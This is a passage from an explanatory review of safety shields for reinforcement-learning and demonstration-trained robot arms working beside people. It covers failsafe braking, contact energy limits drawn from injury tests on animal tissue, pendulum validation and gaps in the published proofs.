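The results vary a lot between test flights, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Still, a shield can clearly hold back an agent that would have learned well alone. With failsafe replacement, the shield stepped in at 41 percent of steps, and training gave the agent little incentive to change because the failsafe controller kept it safe. A small penalty reduced the interventions to 1 percent of steps. That seems to contradict the result with the mobile robot, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty may need careful tuning on other tasks, or may not work at all.

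They also found that, after an intervention, it matters whether the program records the action that the agent proposed or the one that the robot carried out. PPO is designed for training data that come from the agent's current behavior. When the program recorded the substituted random actions, the shield ended up intervening in more than 80 percent of steps with both versions of PPO. Shielded agents may also learn more slowly because they don't see what happens after an unsafe action, which can teach an agent how the system behaves.

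The 2022 shield for robot arms uses failsafe replacement, substituting braking for unsafe actions, although this method was among the weaker options for the drone when there was no penalty. The shield uses it because the alternatives, drawing from the set of safe actions or projecting onto it, require computing that set, which takes too long near a moving person. The researchers could compute it for the drone. Braking along the planned path may also disturb learning less than a failsafe controller that takes the drone somewhere else, but the benchmark did not test that.

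Masking has improved since the survey. The 2022 version works only if the safe set is a box centred on the full range of actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) introduced three methods for more general convex sets. One cuts off the part of the agent's probability distribution that lies outside the set. All three methods still require someone to compute the set first.

### Tasks that need cooperation

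In *Human-Robot Gym*, agents did better when they only had to avoid a person than when they had to work with one. Thumm, Trost and Althoff tested six of its eight tasks, always with the shield on. Their agents solved the reaching task and the task of picking up and placing an object. They had partial success at lifting something together with a person and at handing an object over. They did not solve taking an object from a person's hand or stacking blocks in turns with a person.

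We can't tell from these results how much of the difficulty came from the shield, because they include no unshielded agents for comparison. Thumm and colleagues attribute the difficulty to handling objects and the complexity of human movement. That is plausible, since the agents did best where both were simple and did not get stuck on the tasks that only required them to stay out of the way.

Most of the tasks rewarded the agent only on success, and on these, giving it some of a human designer's knowledge helped. One technique started episodes partway through a successful run by a hand-written controller. Another gave extra reward for choosing actions similar to that controller's. With the extra reward, the agent placed objects correctly almost every time and outperformed the controller it was imitating. The extra reward requires a controller that can provide actions for comparison throughout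 training. On tasks that already rewarded gradual progress, the designer's knowledge made no difference.

The benchmark also addresses a weakness of the 2022 experiments, which used a single recording of a person. For the lifting task, the researchers trained agents on seven recorded movements and tested them on two others, and repeated this with five different splits. The agents did only slightly worse on the unfamiliar movements, though nine recordings of one task are a small sample of how people move.

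### Controllers trained on demonstrations

In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Walter, Markgraf and colleagues argue that the shield should be on during training, because an agent that trains without one may come to rely on unsafe states and then fail when a shield rules them out. On three simulated control tasks, their shielded agents matched or outperformed unshielded ones.

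Many recent robot controllers never get this practice. A diffusion policy learns from recordings of people steering a robot through a task and produces movements by gradually turning random noise into a sequence of actions. People usually record these demonstrations without a safety mechanism, so the policy may not have learned how to continue after a shield pushes the arm aside.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, therefore have the shield brake the arm along its planned path. They also give the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds. The policy's input is much the same whether the arm has stopped halfway or is passing through the same point, so the policy can continue as usual.

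Earlier versions of the shield accepted one goal at a time and planned to stop there. A diffusion policy outputs a series of small movements, so the arm would have had to stop after each one or skip some. Römer and colleagues instead compute the fastest smooth motion through the next few positions, which the shield then checks. In simulation, this raised the average success rate by 28 percentage points.

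They compared their method with a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from danger. A filter based on one replaces an unsafe command with the nearest command that keeps the robot from approaching danger too quickly, which is a form of action projection and often makes the arm swerve. The simulated tasks were lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg, while a ball moved across the table. The policies learned from 200 demonstrations per task, and the table gives success rates over 100 runs:

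| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, unsafe | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| New motion planning, braking switched off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Path braking, stop before contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| Path braking, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The advantage of "up to 68 %" in the abstract is in percentage points, the difference between 72 and 4 percent. It also compares a method that may touch the ball with one that may not. When both follow the no-contact rule, the gap is 65 points. Braking itself barely lowered performance, but the system around it lowered the average from 91 to 70 percent before the shield had braked once. Römer and colleagues attribute this drop mostly to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles.

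The real-robot comparison is more informative, because a barrier function that fails almost every run is a weak baseline. A Franka arm had to put red blocks in a box while a person took the green ones. Over 30 runs, it succeeded 80 percent of the time with path braking and 43 percent with the barrier function. Plots of the gripper's path show that the barrier function pushed the arm out of the region the demonstrations covered. With no filter, the arm succeeded in 77 percent of runs, but it violated the safety condition in every run.

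Path braking did about as well as no filter in the other tests too. Across sorting, feeding and taking blocks from a person's hand, the average success rate was 80 percent with the filter and 79 percent without it. The feeding runs used a printed face, and a real person took part only in a demonstration. With 30 runs per test, a loss of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

An arm that only brakes along its path can't get around something that stays in the way. The moving ball and the sorter's hand eventually cleared the path, but if a person leaned on the table in its way, the arm would stay stopped. The agent in the 2022 experiment could learn a detour because its shield was on while it trained near a person. A policy trained on demonstrations can learn one only if someone recorded it, and Römer and colleagues leave replanning around stationary obstacles to future work.

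## Can the robot touch a person and still be provably safe?

A robot that must stop before anyone can reach it is of limited use for handing over parts or sharing an assembly job. SARA shield therefore has a second mode, based on power and force limiting, that allows contact when the arm carries too little energy to injure anyone. Thumm and colleagues described this mode in a 2024 preprint, which the TUMcps group's *SARA shield* code page lists as a 2026 article in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*.

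A hand can withstand much more energy from an impact if it is free to move away. A free hand recoils, while a hand trapped against a table has to absorb the blow. A controller that can't tell the two cases apart must apply the limit for trapped hands everywhere. Thumm and colleagues use reachable sets to prove, before any contact, which kind of contact could occur.

### The contact rule

The control cycle stays the same and only the test changes. For every link, body part and time interval, one of these conditions must now hold:

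- The link and the body part cannot touch.
- They could touch, but the body part cannot be clamped, and the link's kinetic energy is below the limit for unconstrained contact.
- The body part could be clamped, and the link's kinetic energy is below a stricter limit.

Suppose a person could reach the gripper in as little as 0.15 seconds. In the older mode, the arm must be able to stop within that time. In the new mode, it only has to slow down enough for contact to be safe, so it can keep its speed for longer and then move forward slowly where it would previously have stopped. Every failsafe trajectory still ends in a full stop, so the induction proof still holds.

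### Ruling out clamping

By default, the shield treats clamping as possible if a body part could touch both the robot and a fixed surface, or two robot links at once. Near a workbench, this condition is met most of the time, so Thumm and colleagues prove that there are three kinds of exception in which clamping cannot occur.

The simplest exception is a gap that stays wider than the body part. The shield uses 95th-percentile body widths from a German standard. Some people are wider than that, so the researchers assume that somebody tells the system when a particularly large person is working next to the robot. Another exception is a pair of links that can never close on each other, which many robot arms have by design.

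The remaining exception applies when every point on the link is moving away from the surface, including the far end, which rotation could swing toward it. Let **n** be the direction pointing away from the surface, **v** the velocity of one end of the link, **ω** the link's angular velocity and *l* its length plus its radius. Every point moves away at a speed of at least **n**·**v** − *l*‖**n** × **ω**‖. If this bound is positive, the link cannot press anything against the surface. The revised paper also subtracts allowances for tracking error and for changes in speed during the interval.

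The first version of the proof mistakenly added the rotation term here instead of subtracting it. If a half-metre link turns at 1 radian per second while its near end retreats from a table at 0.1 m/s, its tip could be approaching the table at 0.4 m/s, but the original formula gives a retreat of at least 0.6 m/s. A shield using that formula could have applied the lenient limit to an arm closing on someone's hand. The revision corrects the sign, but the error shows that a safety proof needs independent checking as much as the software does.

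A gap that is wide enough for one hand may be too narrow for two hands lying on top of each other. The shield therefore merges body parts that could touch into one wider part and applies the lowest of their energy limits. It does not merge pairs that cannot be clamped together, such as parts of the same arm.

All of this requires a list of every fixed object that could trap someone. On the code page, an engineer enters the table, walls and fixtures as simple boxes. If someone leaves a heavy trolley beside the arm and nobody lists it, the shield may treat a hand between the two as free to move. For a sharp-cornered tool, this mistake raises the permitted energy almost nineteenfold.

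### How much energy a link carries

The kinetic energy of the whole arm is ½ **q̇**ᵀ*B*(**q**)**q̇**, where **q̇** contains the joint speeds and *B* describes how the arm's mass is distributed in posture **q**. For a contact with link *i*, the shield recalculates the energy with the speeds of all later joints set to zero. The wrist's speed doesn't affect the elbow's movement, for example, so it shouldn't count towards the energy of a blow from the elbow.

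Earlier methods often used the effective mass, which is the mass a person would feel when hit at a particular point from a particular direction. Nobody knows that direction in advance, but the energy formula doesn't need it. For any direction, the formula's result is never lower than ½*mv*², where *m* is the effective mass and *v* is the contact speed. The shield may therefore overestimate a blow, which errs on the side of safety.

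The table uses *v* = √(2*T*/*m*) to convert the energy limits *T* for a hand into speeds for an arm with an effective mass *m* of 4.26 kg, the value in one of the experiments. These speeds are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The real shield would allow at most these speeds. A "wedge" is a straight 90-degree ridge, an "edge" is the pointed corner of a block, and a "sheet" is a plate about 1.5 mm thick.

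| Tool shape | Limit if clamped | Speed | Limit if free | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.65 m/s |

It also helps to know which body part the robot might hit. For a pointed object and a head that is free to move, the 2024 version sets the limit at 0.077 J, or about 0.19 m/s for the same arm. This limit comes from a study of eye injuries and corresponds to a less than 5 percent chance of scratching the cornea. A robot that couldn't tell a hand from a face would have to observe it near both.

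Thumm and colleagues object to ISO's reduced-speed mode, which caps the robot at 250 mm/s. Their own energy limits show that a safe speed depends on the type of contact. At 250 mm/s, the example arm carries 0.13 J, which is more than six times the limit for a pointed corner and a clamped hand, but only about a third of the limit for a free hand.

They also criticise ISO's 2016 specification for estimating the mass behind a blow as half the robot's total mass. Robin Kirschner, an injury researcher at TUM, and others had already shown that this estimate is wrong and that the effective mass should replace it.

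### How much more work the robot gets done

The efficiency study had 30 trials with six people and five tasks, including a puzzle, screwing and stacking. With SARA shield, the robot made 92.6 percent of the progress it would have made without any protection. It made 59.2 percent when it had to stop before contact, and 6.8 percent when it stopped for anyone inside a fixed zone. In a separate comparison on a real robot, the figures were 93.7 percent with the shield and 55.9 percent with the stop-before-contact mode.

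The fixed zone does so badly because someone is in it almost all the time during a shared task. It models a light curtain realistically but is an easy baseline to beat. According to the code page, tasks finish only 15.9 percent faster than with the best-performing existing approach. That approach is presumably another method that permits contact, because SARA shield's lead over stopping before contact is much larger, at 56 percent in the study's figures.

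The benefit also depends on the task. When Römer and colleagues allowed gentle contact for controllers trained on demonstrations, the success rate barely rose. But they measured whether the robot finished, and an arm that moves forward slowly instead of waiting mostly saves time.

### Where the limits for sharp tools come from

ISO's limits cover blunt contact. For sharp tools, Thumm and colleagues relied on experiments by Kirschner's group, which used dead animal tissue in place of human hands. The limits for clamped hands come from *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), which reports 351 impacts on pig dew claws (the small toes at the back of the foot) and 117 on chicken drumsticks.

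Kirschner, Yang and colleagues studied impacts on unclamped hands in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024). They swung a weighted pendulum into pig feet mounted on a second pendulum, which could recoil like an arm. Of 720 impacts, 333 cut the skin and 19 damaged a tendon or bone. The masses and speeds that caused injury were more than double those for clamped tissue, which supports the shield's distinction between clamped and free contact.

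The data support the exact limits less well. The 0.375 J limit for an edge equals the energy of a 3 kg robot moving at 0.5 m/s. Below that speed, an edge never cut the skin when the recoiling pendulum had the mass of a hand and forearm, but it did in 16.7 percent of tests when the pendulum had roughly the mass of a whole arm. Some of those impacts may have exceeded 0.375 J, since the striking pendulum weighed up to 9 kg, but the limit leaves little margin. The slowest tests were also imprecise, averaging 0.34 m/s against a target of 0.25 m/s.

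Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, calculated energy thresholds directly from the earlier data. They cite SARA shield as a promising approach, but several of their thresholds are lower than the shield's limits. For head-on impacts on a free hand, the highest threshold for any of the three shapes is 0.91 J, while the shield allows 2.0 J for a wedge. The lowest threshold, 0.153 J, is almost certainly for the edge, which did the most damage in the 2024 tests. The shield allows 0.375 J for an edge. A limit of 0.153 J would restrict the example arm to 0.27 m/s instead of 0.42 m/s.

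They also carried out 1,080 new tests with glancing impacts, which caused fewer injuries. The thresholds for these impacts were 2.68 J for the wedge, 0.78 J for the edge and 1.10 J for the sheet, all above the shield's limits. But if the direction of a blow isn't known, the shield's limits have to be set for a head-on one. For clamped hands, the new thresholds lie between 0.050 and 0.087 J. The shield's limit for an edge is below this range, but its 0.11 J limit for a sheet is above it.

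Injury is possible even below these thresholds, because each is the energy below which 5 percent of the observed injuries occurred. Kirschner and colleagues expect human skin to be no tougher than pig skin, so the right limits for people may be lower. Thumm and colleagues extrapolate further by assuming that skin on the rest of the body resembles a dew claw. None of the tests used a sharpened blade.

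The 2024 version of the shield paper is inconsistent about whether its limits prevent all injuries. In one place they "empirically exclude injuries", and in another they allow only minor skin injuries. The second description fits the evidence better. Kirschner and colleagues note that even a paper cut is unacceptable under current standards.

None of this affects the proof that the robot stays below a given energy. The limits are settings in a configuration file, and an engineer can lower them without changing the method. The robot would then have to slow down more, so the efficiency experiments would need to be repeated.

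### Testing the energy limit on a real arm

Thumm and colleagues tested contacts on a real arm with force measurements and a pendulum. A force reading is an indirect test because it depends on what the robot hits as well as its energy. An ideal spring of stiffness *k* that absorbs energy *T* pushes back with a peak force of √(2*kT*), so quadrupling the stiffness doubles the peak force at the same energy.

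In the pendulum test, the arm struck a stiff pendulum and stopped. The researchers tracked how high the pendulum swung to calculate the energy it had received. They tested five energy limits for the shield, between 0.1 and 0.7 J, with pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kg. They repeated each combination five times, but left out the heaviest pendulum at the highest limit to protect the robot. In all 145 collisions, the pendulum received less energy than the limit.

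This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a pendulum receives all of the robot's energy only if the two have equal masses and the collision is perfectly elastic. In general, the share it receives is

(1 + *e*)² · *m*₁*m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *e* is the speed at which they separate divided by the speed at which they approached. The masses were well chosen, since several pendulums were close to the arm's 4.26 kg. But if *e* were 0.6, a pendulum of equal mass would receive only 64 percent of the energy, and a robot carrying one and a half times its permitted energy would still pass.

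Conservation of energy means that the pendulum's energy can't exceed the robot's. In the 2024 version, Thumm and colleagues reverse this and argue that the robot's energy can't have exceeded the pendulum's. They do acknowledge that their assumption of an elastic collision may be incorrect, because at higher speeds the pendulum received far less energy than the limit. Measuring the arm's joint speeds at impact and putting them into the energy formula would be a more direct check, although it would still depend on knowing the mass of each link.

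ISO's 2016 specification makes the opposite assumption about collisions. It treats the impact as fully inelastic and assumes that the body part absorbs all the lost energy, as Hoffmann explains in the lecture slides *Humanoid robots* (2024). Under these assumptions, if a 4.26 kg robot hits a free hand of 0.6 kg, about 12 percent of the robot's energy goes into the hand's tissue. The shield compares the robot's entire energy with the limit, so it is cautious for blunt contact with a free hand. The shield has no such margin for sharp tools, because Kirschner's group also measured the entire energy of the striking pendulum.

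### What if the person is moving too?

The shield allows for people moving at up to their assumed top speed when it checks whether contact is possible, but it uses only the robot's speed to calculate how hard the contact would be. Thumm and colleagues assume that a person "does not actively move into hurtful contact", which would mean that the person and the robot never approach each other faster than the robot is moving.

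Most methods that permit contact make this assumption, but it leaves out ordinary accidents as well as reckless behavior. Two colleagues reaching for the same screw can knock hands by accident. If the example arm and a hand move towards each other at 0.42 m/s each, the impact has four times the energy it would have with a stationary hand, because the closing speed doubles. If the hand moves at 2 m/s, the impact has 33 times the energy. The shield would have allowed the robot's motion in both cases.

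The older mode doesn't have this gap, because it rules out contact with a moving robot. Counting the person's speed in the energy check would close the gap, but then even a barely moving robot would exceed the limit for an edge at a closing speed of 2 m/s. An engineer could reserve the contact mode for blunt tools, or use a lower hand speed for the energy check than for the contact check. The lower speed would cover gentle collisions and leave out fast ones, much as the 2 m/s limit already does for contact detection.

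### A slow robot can still crush a hand

Kinetic energy determines how hard the first impact is, but it doesn't limit how hard the motors push afterwards. An arm that has come to rest against somebody's hand has no kinetic energy, but its controller may still be driving it towards the next planned position. ISO therefore distinguishes the first half-second of contact, when the force peaks, from the sustained squeeze that can follow if the body part is clamped.

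SARA shield covers only the first phase and leaves the second to a separate reaction that detects the contact and relieves the pressure. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, describes a framework that chooses such reactions and aims to let the robot resume its task safely. The shield is still needed because the initial force peak has largely passed by the time the robot detects a collision from its motor currents. But the guarantee for a clamped hand is incomplete until someone also proves that the robot will detect the contact and let go in time.
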